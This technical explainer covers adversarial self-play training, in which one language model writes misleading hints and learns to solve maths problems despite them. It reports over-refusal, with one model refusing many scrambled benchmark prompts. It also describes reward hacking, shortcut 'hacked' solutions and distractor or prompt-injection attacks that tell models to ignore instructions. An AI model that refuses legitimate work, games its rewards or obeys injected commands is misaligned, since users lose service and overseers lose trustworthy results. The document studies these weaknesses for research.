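# Adversarial self-play for language-model reasoning: one model that writes misleading context and learns to solve problems despite it

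## What is reinforcement learning with checked answers, and what does this method add to it?

Adversarial self-play for reasoning trains a language model in two roles. In one, the model writes misleading text about a problem, and in the other, it must solve the problem with that text in its prompt. The method extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now the usual way to train language models to reason. In that approach, a program checks final answers, and training makes correct solutions more likely.

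A competition problem illustrates the two roles. The task is to find every triple of positive integers (a, b, c) for which multiplying any two of the numbers and subtracting the third always gives a power of 2. The accompanying hint is to assume, by symmetry, that a = b = c. Each of the three results is then a(a − 1), and since neighbouring integers share no factor, both a and a − 1 must be powers of 2. That forces a = 2, so the hint's conclusion is that (2, 2, 2) is likely the only solution. The algebra is correct, but symmetry doesn't justify assuming that a = b = c. It only means that reordering a solution gives another solution. There are 16 ordered triples that work: (2, 2, 2) and every reordering of (2, 2, 3), (2, 6, 11) and (3, 5, 7).

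A language model with 4 billion parameters wrote that hint. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same model working on the problem with and without it. Without the hint, the model found all 16 triples. With the hint, it looked beyond (2, 2, 2) and found two of the three other families, but stopped before trying (2, 6, 11).

Training rewards the model both for writing hints that lower its own success rate and for answering correctly despite them. This is meant to teach the model to check what it reads before relying on it, and to reason better on ordinary problems too.

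Two works from 2026 are central. In January, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) introduced GASP in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. GASP replaces a passage of the model's own unfinished reasoning with a plausible error. Seirênes, which Zhang and colleagues published in May, puts the misleading text beside the problem, as in the case above.

### Policy, rollout, verifier

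A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the model continues from the lengthened text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision process in which the situation is the question plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, written π<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the model's weights. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the policy is also a distribution over complete texts.

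A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy. Because sampling is random, eight rollouts on the same problem can contain different reasoning and end in different answers.

The *verifier* is a program that compares a rollout's final answer with the known correct one and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Parsing answers is hard because the same number can be written as a fraction, a decimal or a formula. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided this by rewriting problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, if an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten problem asked for a + b + c.

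A verifier of this kind scores only the final answer. It gives 1 to a rollout that reaches the right answer despite a false step, and 0 to a careful derivation with a slip in its last line. The alternative is a reward model, a second network trained to grade responses, but it has a worse weakness. Training against it tends to produce responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. *DAPO* cites this problem as its reason for using a fixed rule.

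*Clean RL*, in the sense used from here on, is reinforcement learning with a verifier on problems shown with nothing added. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, which for 1-or-0 marks is simply the probability of a correct final answer, averaged over the training problems. The loop has four steps:

1. Sample a group of rollouts for one problem.
2. Run the verifier on each.
3. Compare the marks within the group.
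4. Adjust the weights so that the better rollouts become more probable and the worse ones less so.

This training requires only problems and their final answers, not worked solutions. However, the model can learn only from responses it generates itself. Liu and colleagues point out that if the model never samples a correct response to a problem, it receives no reward to learn from.

### How GRPO turns marks into updates

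A reward of 1 is more informative on a problem the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. The algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy and trained alongside it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and uses the average reward of all attempts at the same problem, including the one being scored.

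For a problem q, let the policy produce G rollouts o₁, …, o<sub>G</sub> with rewards R₁, …, R<sub>G</sub>. The *advantage* of rollout i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In words: take the rollout's reward, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the marks differ from one another. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step in a response that ended well. (In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came mainly from a learned reward model. The formula works the same way with a verifier's marks.)

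The advantages then enter an objective that the weight update tries to increase. Token t of rollout i contributes a term m:

$$m_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

Averaging these terms over a rollout's tokens gives the rollout a score S, and averaging the scores over the group, less a penalty for drift, gives the objective J:

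$$S_i=\frac{m_{i,1}+\dots+m_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|},\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

- 𝔼 is the average over training problems and over the rollouts sampled for them.
- |o<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and t counts through them.
- ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is a ratio: the probability that the policy now gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability it gave when it produced the rollout. It starts at 1 and moves as the weights change.
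- clip(…) holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, commonly 0.2.
- D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the policy has drifted from a frozen reference copy π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. Many recent systems set β to zero, Seirênes among them.

The minimum and the clip together limit how far a few samples can move the policy in one update. When a rollout has a positive advantage, making its tokens more probable raises the objective until the ratio reaches 1 + ε. Past that point the clipped term is smaller, so the minimum selects it and a further increase gains nothing. When the advantage is negative, making the tokens less probable raises the objective only until the ratio falls to 1 − ε.

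### When all the marks agree

Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. Li and colleagues give the general form for k correct rollouts out of G, where the advantage is √((G − k)/k) for a correct rollout and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong one.

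If the eight rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The update from that problem is then zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
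| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with 1-or-0 rewards, and setting aside the clip and the drift penalty, a GRPO update on one problem equals the standard deviation of the rewards times a direction. The direction leads from the average wrong rollout toward the average correct one. The multiplier is therefore largest when half the rollouts are correct, and zero when they are all correct or all wrong. With one correct rollout out of eight, the multiplier is still fairly large, but the update is noisy because the "correct" average comes from a single rollout.

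Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% when the model solves the problem half the time and about 66% when it solves it one time in twenty. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous overall.

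Much of the design of Seirênes and GASP follows from this fact. The solver gets no update when misleading text makes all eight rollouts fail or when it makes none of them fail. To be useful, the text has to make only some of them fail, and which text does this changes as the model improves.

### DAPO and Dr. GRPO

Researchers have revised GRPO many times, and two of the revisions are clean baselines for Seirênes. Both still learn by comparing right and wrong answers within a group.

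DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This stops the number of useful groups from shrinking as the model masters more problems, but the model learns nothing from the problems it discards. DAPO also loosens the upper clipping limit. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Unlikely tokens therefore stay unlikely, and the policy's responses become more and more alike. *DAPO* raises the upper ε to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, and Zhang and colleagues use the same values. It also gives every token equal weight regardless of the length of its rollout, penalises overlong responses, and drops the drift penalty.

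Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), from Liu and colleagues, removes two divisions from GRPO. The first, by response length (1/|o<sub>i</sub>|), spreads a wrong rollout's penalty over all its tokens. A wrong answer of 5,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of one with 500, and training drifts toward long wrong answers. The second, by the standard deviation, gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a group with one correct rollout out of eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Neither algorithm gets any training signal from a group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

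### One set of weights, two roles

GRPO doesn't require the prompt to be a maths problem. The policy is a distribution over responses given a prompt, so the same weights give a different distribution when the prompt changes. For example, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on five mathematics benchmarks and changed only the template around the question. Average accuracy was 38.2% with no template and 0.0% with a template that asked for the reasoning and the answer inside special tags.

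Role prompting uses this dependence. In Seirênes, the *adversary* is the policy prompted to act as an "adversarial math tutor". It must write a short hint that mixes sound observations with misdirection, without giving away the answer or saying anything blatantly false. Its prompt also lists common mistakes it can use, starting with too much trust in symmetry, which is the trick in the hint about powers of 2. The *reasoner* is the same policy under an ordinary prompt containing the problem, a request to reason step by step, and sometimes the hint, introduced as something that might help "or not". GASP calls its two roles the polluter and the agent. Li and colleagues keep the agent's usual system prompt, without adding advice to look out for errors, so that any gain in robustness has to come from the training.

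Both roles use the same weights, θ, so an update from either role affects both. This alone doesn't tell us whether practice at writing misleading context would help the model recognize it or interfere with solving problems.

In self-play, a learner trains against an opponent derived from itself. A well-known early example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, which trained partly on games against earlier versions of itself. The opponent gets stronger as the learner does, so no one has to prepare harder material. In 2025, several projects, including R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SPICE, applied self-play to language-model reasoning by having one role propose tasks and another solve them. A model that invents its own problems needs a source of correct answers. Absolute Zero gets them by running code, while SPICE draws on a collection of documents.

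Seirênes and GASP change the text around a problem but not the problem itself. The known answer stays correct whatever the adversary writes, so the verifier from clean RL works without modification. The adversary's reward also comes from this verifier. The training program runs the reasoner with the misleading text in place and checks how often it still gets the answer right, rather than grading the text directly.

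## Why would misleading context make a model reason better?

The argument for the method starts from a limit of the verifier, which checks the answer and not the reasoning behind it. It has four steps:

1. A model can solve many clean problems by a shortcut, meaning a method that gives the right answer without establishing it.
2. The verifier gives a shortcut the same reward as sound reasoning, so clean RL reinforces both.
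3. Misleading context makes shortcuts fail more often than it makes sound reasoning fail.
4. Training under misleading context therefore favours sound reasoning, and the model keeps reasoning that way when the misleading text is gone.

Zhang and colleagues make a version of this argument for Seirênes. They propose that distracting context exposes shortcuts that clean problems may leave hidden. The first two steps have direct evidence. For the third, many experiments show that misleading text lowers accuracy, but few show that it does so by breaking shortcuts. The fourth step is a conjecture.

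To illustrate how GRPO could produce the effect, suppose half of a model's rollouts follow the first approach the prompt suggests without checking it, and the other half check it. On the clean problem, the first approach usually works, and checking sometimes introduces a mistake. When the prompt contains a misleading hint, the first approach is usually wrong.

| Behaviour | Success, clean | Average advantage, clean | Success, with hint | Average advantage, with hint |
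|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the first approach | 90% | +0.14 | 20% | −0.41 |
| Checks | 80% | −0.14 | 60% | +0.41 |

The update makes checking slightly less likely on the clean problem and more likely on the problem with the hint, where the effect is about three times as large.

### Shortcuts earn full marks

A model asked for the largest value of abc, where a, b and c are positive numbers that add up to 3, can assume by symmetry that a = b = c and get the correct answer, 1. The verifier accepts the answer, so training reinforces the assumption, even though the same assumption misses 15 of the 16 triples in the powers-of-2 problem.

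Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often recent models do something like this. They called a correct solution "hacked" if it replaced an essential step with guessing, numerical search, or testing a candidate without ruling out others. The rate rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that counted as correct were hacked, with GPT-5.5 at 21%.

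These numbers come from an automatic judge, which agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions. It missed 39% of the hacks the experts found, and the published rates imply that about a third of the solutions it flagged weren't hacks according to the experts. Sound reasoning can also count as a hack under the definition used. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root and tested nearby numbers until a product matched. This establishes the answer, because a number has only one prime factorisation, but it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test.

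*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) provides further evidence. It tests a model based on Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards for final answers alone, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and measures the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. This share keeps rising with N when only the answer has to be right, but it is much lower and levels off as N approaches 64 when the reasoning has to be right too.

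When a model reaches a right answer through flawed steps, whether the verifier is wrong to accept it depends on what the designer wanted to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, counts this as a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning. It adds that a policy can learn to exploit a systematic error but not a random one. If a shortcut works on a whole family of problems, the error is systematic.

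### What happens when the context misleads

The most direct test of step 3 would be to find the rollouts that use a shortcut and see whether misleading text hurts them more than the others. The existing experiments test it less directly.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a competition dataset, in two ways. One edit left the original method usable, while the other, though nearly as small on the page, made that method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the first kind of edit and 78.5% of the second. All 18 models tested did worse on the second kind.

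In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten seated around a table, and the probability that they are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the edited version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The answer is 1/36, because the second presenter must be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

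Part of the drop occurs simply because the edited problems are also harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to reusing the original problem's method or assumptions. They also found that even true context could mislead a model, since showing it the original problem with its correct solution could make it do worse on the edited one.

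Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interfered with a model's reasoning and left the problem unchanged. They chose problems the model could solve, cut its reasoning off partway, and inserted a passage of its own reasoning about a different problem, then let it continue and checked the final answer. On mathematics problems that all 15 open-weight models had solved in every attempt, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9%. A model's accuracy on ordinary mathematics benchmarks was a poor predictor of how often it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark accuracy of the 15, at 82.6%, but recovered 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time.

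That looks like strong support for the shortcut argument, but a follow-up experiment points to another cause. The interruption did most damage at the very start, before the model had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, which usually contains that restatement, average recovery exceeded 83.5% for every model but two. Many of the failures may therefore come from losing track of the question rather than from weak reasoning about it. (AM-Thinking-32B was one of the two exceptions.)

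Irrelevant text in the prompt has a similar effect. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 11 datasets after adding a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", which is text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Average scores fell by between about 8% and 81% relative to scores without the added text. The 81% drop is partly due to the use of the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. The ordinary mean of that model's scores fell by about 45%.

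The effect on mathematics was smaller for some strong models. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on Musique, a question-answering dataset, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME 2025. On the same AIME problems, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93.0% to 90.0%. Other models lost much more, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, which fell from 76.0% to 41.4%, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which fell from 82.7% to 59.3%. These results are relevant to Seirênes because it trains on mathematics, and its smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, is about the size of Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

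The largest drops in accuracy come from attacks that give the model something else to do. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hid a second task in the prompt, such as a competition problem or a logic puzzle, with an instruction to work on it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 96.1% to under 4% with every kind of distractor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 98.0% to between 69.2% and 95.7%. But ordinary prompt injections with no reasoning task, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions, lowered several models' accuracy about as much. A model that abandons a problem because the prompt tells it to has followed the wrong instruction, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly about the problem.

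### Newer models

Tests on models from late 2025 and 2026 separate irrelevant text from text that argues for something false. The strongest models now handle irrelevant text well. *QMFOL* (2026) adds 20 irrelevant rules to logic tasks and reports small declines for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and larger ones for most other models. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models stay stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and at least three stay at 100% with 128. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports changes of at most one point for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash when the reasoning they receive has steps missing or added. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 reversible ways. The frontier models mostly coped, apart from Claude 4.6 Opus, which refused many prompts. Open-weight models lost up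 to 54% of their accuracy on average.

Persuasive falsehoods still mislead models, at least in medicine. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), a focused misleading passage cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 83.1% to 32.6%. With more reasoning effort, the model scored 83.5% on the clean questions and 29.9% on the misleading ones. The same kind of passage misled GPT-5.4 in 36% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%, both with more reasoning switched on. Medical questions often depend on facts that a model can't work out for itself, whereas it can check a false step in a mathematics problem. Like the medical passages, the mathematical hints in Seirênes argue for something false, but the model has everything it needs to refute them.

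### Does clean RL make models easier to mislead?

In their case for GASP, Li and colleagues say that clean RL doesn't explicitly train a model to judge when to distrust its context or how to recover, so any such ability is a by-product. This is a weaker claim than saying that clean RL makes models more fragile, which one might expect if clean RL rewards shortcuts.

In the experiment that seems to support the stronger claim, the text and the table disagree. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. According to the text, the trained version does better without distractors and loses more when they appear. The table shows the opposite in every row. On MATH, the trained version scored 30.3% without distractors and 12.4% with an arithmetic distractor, while the earlier version scored 32.5% and 9.8%. Swapped column headings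 would explain the conflict, but as published, the comparison can't support either side. It also covers only one pair of models.

Li and Goyal's controlled experiment is evidence against the stronger claim. They used ordinary GRPO on clean mathematics problems to train two small models that recovered poorly because they had learned by imitating AM-Thinking-32B. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, more than performance on ordinary benchmarks did, and reached the level of models trained on better teachers. Li and Goyal suggest this happens because imitation shows a model only successful solutions, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failures and rewards it for recovering from them.

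Comparisons between finished reasoning and standard models are mixed. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added irrelevant but natural-sounding facts to Bangla word problems. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, and standard models lost up to 41. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that also process images, where the reasoning-tuned versions are consistently more sensitive to distractions than the models they came from. RL on clean problems can evidently teach some recovery, so the question is whether adversarial training adds to it.

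### From resisting a hint to reasoning better

Step 3 has a difficulty that the experiments on fragility don't address. A hint doesn't change the problem, so a shortcut that gave the right answer before still gives it. For example, if assuming a = b = c gives the largest value of abc, it still does after a hint is added. The edits in *MATH-Perturb* can break such a shortcut because they change the right answer. A hint can break only shortcuts that depend on the prompt, such as using whatever information it contains or following the first plausible plan.

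The powers-of-2 example fits this narrower account. Without the hint, the model found all 16 triples, so there was no hidden shortcut to expose. The hint supplied a bad shortcut, and the model partly followed it. Training on such cases teaches a model to check suggestions. That could still help on problems without misleading context, because a model's own reasoning contains many suggestions, some of them wrong, that it could check in the same way. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the habit carrying over from text that someone else supplied to text that the model wrote itself.

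The model can also earn the reward more easily by ignoring the hint. In the invented example, it would succeed 90% of the time if it ignored the hint and followed the first approach suggested by the problem alone, but 60% of the time if it read the hint and checked it. Training would then favour ignoring the hint, and the model would become resistant to hints without getting better at mathematics.

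Training against distractors can make a model resist them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of models staying on task, and its accuracy on MATH under attack rose by 48 points to 76%. This gain measures resistance to the kind of attack used in training, not better reasoning on clean problems.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment closer to adversarial self-play, training models with GRPO on problems that came with distractors and rewarding only the final answer. With hard negatives in the prompt, the average score of Qwen3-4B rose from 24.6 to 31.5, but that of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B rose only from 41.6 to 42.3. They found that this reward often went to responses that had not filtered out the noise. Adding a second reward, for picking out the useful information, raised the two scores to 33.4 and 44.4. The distractors were written in advance and didn't adapt to the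 model, so this isn't a test of self-play. But it does show that adding bad context doesn't fix the weakness in step 2, which is that the verifier can't check how the model reached its answer.

Misleading hints could also improve the model without breaking any shortcuts, by restoring the training signal on easy problems. When the model nearly always solves a problem, every rollout in most groups is correct, so RL without hints has little left to learn from. A hint that makes some rollouts fail restores the signal, whether or not it breaks a shortcut. Better scores on clean benchmarks would fit either explanation.

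### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers used misleading text as a test long before they trained on it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages and found that this sharply reduced the accuracy of existing systems. In 2023 Shi and colleagues did the same for school arithmetic with GSM-IC, a set of word problems that each contain an irrelevant sentence.

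Training against an opponent came from other fields. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues described adversarial training for image classifiers as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change too small to alter what the image shows, Δ the set of allowed changes, and L the classifier's error. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change, and the outer minimum trains the classifier to withstand it. In Seirênes, the hint replaces δ and the correct answer replaces y. The image work is a discouraging precedent in one respect, because adversarial training usually makes a classifier somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

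Robotics offers a more encouraging example. Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), also from 2017, trained one policy to move a simulated robot while a second learned to push it off balance. The robots did better than normally trained ones even when nothing pushed them, which is the kind of gain Seirênes is meant to produce.

An opponent rewarded only for causing failure can simply make the task impossible. PAIRED, a 2020 method for designing training environments, avoids this by rewarding the designer for regret, which is how much better a second agent does than the learner in the same environment. An impossible maze, for example, earns nothing because both agents fail. Seirênes similarly rewards the adversary for how much the model's success rate drops when the hint is added. The model without the hint corresponds to PAIRED's second agent, so the adversary earns nothing for a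 hint on a problem the model can't solve anyway.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, applied adversarial self-play to language models with a method called SPAG. A model plays a zero-sum word game against a copy of itself. The attacker knows a secret word and wins by getting the defender to say it unknowingly, while the defender wins by guessing the word. The winner can be decided automatically. After imitating GPT-4's play, two open models trained on their own games over three rounds, and their scores improved on a range of reasoning benchmarks. The game contained no mathematics problems, so any benefit to reasoning had to carry over from a quite different activity.

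### Keeping the problem fixed

A system that invents its own problems, as R-Zero, Absolute Zero and SPICE do, doesn't need a supply of problems, but it does need trustworthy answers, which can be difficult to get. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) describes how R-Zero's solver answers each invented problem several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. The proposer, which invents the problems, gets the highest reward when about half of the attempts agree with that answer, and the solver trains on problems where agreement is between 30% and 70%. Training therefore favors problems where the most common answer is a weak guide to the correct one. The proposer also tends to settle into writing problems from a few narrow templates.

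Because the problem is fixed and its answer is known, a wrong answer from the reasoner is a real failure, and the adversary can't earn a reward by writing an ill-posed question. But someone must supply the solved problems, since the adversary can only make existing ones harder to get right, not introduce a new theorem or a new kind of question. GASP narrows the supply further by training only on problems the model already solves reliably, so that a wrong answer mostly reflects the corrupted text rather than a lack of ability.

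Other methods also keep the problem fixed and add text, but the text is meant to help. SAGE adapts its hints to the model so that it answers correctly, and is rewarded, more often. Scaf-GRPO and InT use targeted interventions or guidance from stronger solutions. Like Seirênes, these methods produce groups with a mix of right and wrong answers. A helpful hint is useful on a problem where every rollout fails, because it lets some succeed, whereas a misleading hint is useful where every rollout succeeds, because it makes some fail. Helpful hints can therefore extend what a model is able to solve, while misleading ones mostly test whether it can still solve problems it already solves without them.

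## How does one training round work when the same model misleads and solves?

A Seirênes round takes one problem with a known answer and generates 26 texts about it, all from the same version of the weights. In the default setting it has three stages:

1. The reasoner answers the problem eight times with nothing added.
2. The adversary reads the problem and writes two hints.
3. The reasoner answers eight times with one hint in its prompt and eight times with the other.

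The verifier checks all 24 answers against the original known answer. Zhang and colleagues process 256 problems at a time, which gives 2,048 clean rollouts, 512 hints and 4,096 hinted rollouts. They cap each rollout at 16,384 tokens and each hint at 2,048.

The adversary sees only the problem, not the answer or the eight clean attempts, so it can't aim a hint at a mistake the reasoner has just made or check that the method it recommends is wrong. If a problem is hard for the model, the adversary may recommend the right method by accident. Only stage 3 shows whether the hint misled the reasoner.

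### The two prompts

Besides too much trust in symmetry, the adversary's prompt suggests several mistakes to build a hint on: treating a special case as typical, confusing necessary with sufficient conditions, optimising the wrong quantity, or choosing an attractive but wrong substitution or invariant (a quantity that stays the same throughout a process). The hint must be specific to the problem and must not contain detailed calculations or a final answer. Its true and misleading parts can come in any order.

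Only the prompt imposes these rules. The adversary's reward depends entirely on the reasoner's marks, so a hint that breaks a rule can get as high a reward as one that follows it, and later hints could drift from the instructions. The hint about powers of 2 breaks two rules by working through the algebra and ending with a proposed answer, but that answer was incomplete, so it didn't give the solution away.

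In stage 3, the reasoner's prompt introduces the hint with the notice "Here's a hint that might help you solve the question, or not." This notice separates the problem from the added text and leaves the reasoner free to ignore that text. It doesn't disclose that the hint is meant to mislead, but it still makes the task easier than many real cases, because misleading text seldom comes with a warning that it may not help.

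The stage 1 prompt has neither the notice nor a hint, so a difference in success between the stages includes both the effect of adding any text and the effect of that text being misleading. Zhang and colleagues say that their sampling "isolates the causal impact of the adversarial context". That is right for the added text as a whole, but measuring the effect of the misleading content separately would require another set of rollouts with a harmless hint under the same notice, which Seirênes doesn't include.

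### The gap

For a problem q, the clean success rate is the average of the eight marks from stage 1:

$$\hat p(q)=\frac{R_1+\dots+R_8}{8}$$

For a hint h, the hinted success rate is the average of the eight marks from the rollouts that had h in the prompt:

$$\hat p(q,h)=\frac{R^{(h)}_1+\dots+R^{(h)}_8}{8}$$

The gap is the difference, and it is the adversary's reward:

$$\hat\Delta(q,h)=\hat p(q)-\hat p(q,h)$$

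The hats mark these as estimates. Each one uses eight samples to approximate how often the model would succeed over a very large number of attempts.

Suppose the reasoner solves a problem in six of its eight clean rollouts. It solves the same problem in two of eight rollouts with hint A and seven of eight with hint B. The reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 for hint A and 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125 for hint B. The table adds a hard problem and an easy one. Its last column gives the GRPO advantages for the reasoner's hinted rollouts.

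| Case | Clean | With hint | Adversary's reward | Lowest and highest possible reward | Advantages in the hinted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint A | 6/8 | 2/8 | +0.5 | −0.25 to +0.75 | +1.73 correct, −0.58 wrong |
| Hint B | 6/8 | 7/8 | −0.125 | −0.25 to +0.75 | +0.38 correct, −2.65 wrong |
| Hard problem | 1/8 | 0/8 | +0.125 | −0.875 to +0.125 | none |
| Easy problem, hint resisted | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0 | 0 to +1 | none |

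The limits on the reward follow from the fact that a success rate lies between 0 and 1. The adversary does best when every hinted rollout fails. The hinted success rate is then 0, and the reward equals the clean success rate. It does worst when every hinted rollout succeeds, which makes the reward the clean success rate minus 1. So

$$-(1-\hat p(q))\ \le\ \hat\Delta(q,h)\ \le\ \hat p(q)$$

On the hard problem, the adversary can earn at most 0.125, because the reasoner succeeded only once without the hint. It can lose up to 0.875 if the hint helps. On the easy problem, it can earn as much as 1. A large reward therefore requires both a problem that the model usually solves on its own and a hint that makes it fail.

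Zhang and colleagues add that using the gap as the reward penalizes the adversary little when it fails to mislead the reasoner. When the reasoner solves an easy problem both with and without the hint, the reward is about zero, so training doesn't push the adversary away from a hint that failed only because the problem was too easy.

### Three losses

A loss is a quantity that training tries to reduce. Seirênes has one for each kind of text that the round produces.

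The *clean loss* is the negative of the GRPO objective J, computed on the eight clean rollouts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}=-J(q;\ o_1,\dots,o_8)$$

This loss is the same as in clean RL. In the example with six correct rollouts, each correct one has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Zhang and colleagues keep this loss so that the model still trains on the original task as well as on hints.

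The *adversary loss* applies to the words of the hints:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{2}\hat\Delta(q,h_k)\,\frac{1}{|h_k|}\sum_{t=1}^{|h_k|}\log\pi_\theta\big(h_{k,t}\mid q,\,h_{k,<t}\big)$$

Here h<sub>k,t</sub> is token t of hint k, h<sub>k,&lt;t</sub> is the part of the hint before it, and |h<sub>k</sub>| is the number of tokens in the hint. The last term is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives each token. The loss is a form of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992 that multiplies the log-probability of an action by its reward. Reducing the loss makes hints with a positive gap more probable and hints with a negative gap less probable, in proportion to the gap. If hints A and B have the same length, the push toward A is four times as strong as the push away from B. Training treats the gap as a fixed number, so this loss directly trains only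 the model's hint writing, although both roles share the same weights.

The *hinted loss* applies GRPO to the stage 3 rollouts, with a separate group for each hint:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{hinted}}=-\frac{J(q+h_1;\ \text{its 8 rollouts})+J(q+h_2;\ \text{its 8 rollouts})}{2}$$

Here q + h is the problem with the hint added. The training program leaves out any group whose marks are all the same, and averages over the problems that have at least one group left. The reasoner earns 1 for a correct final answer, as usual, and nothing extra for noticing or mentioning that a hint is wrong.

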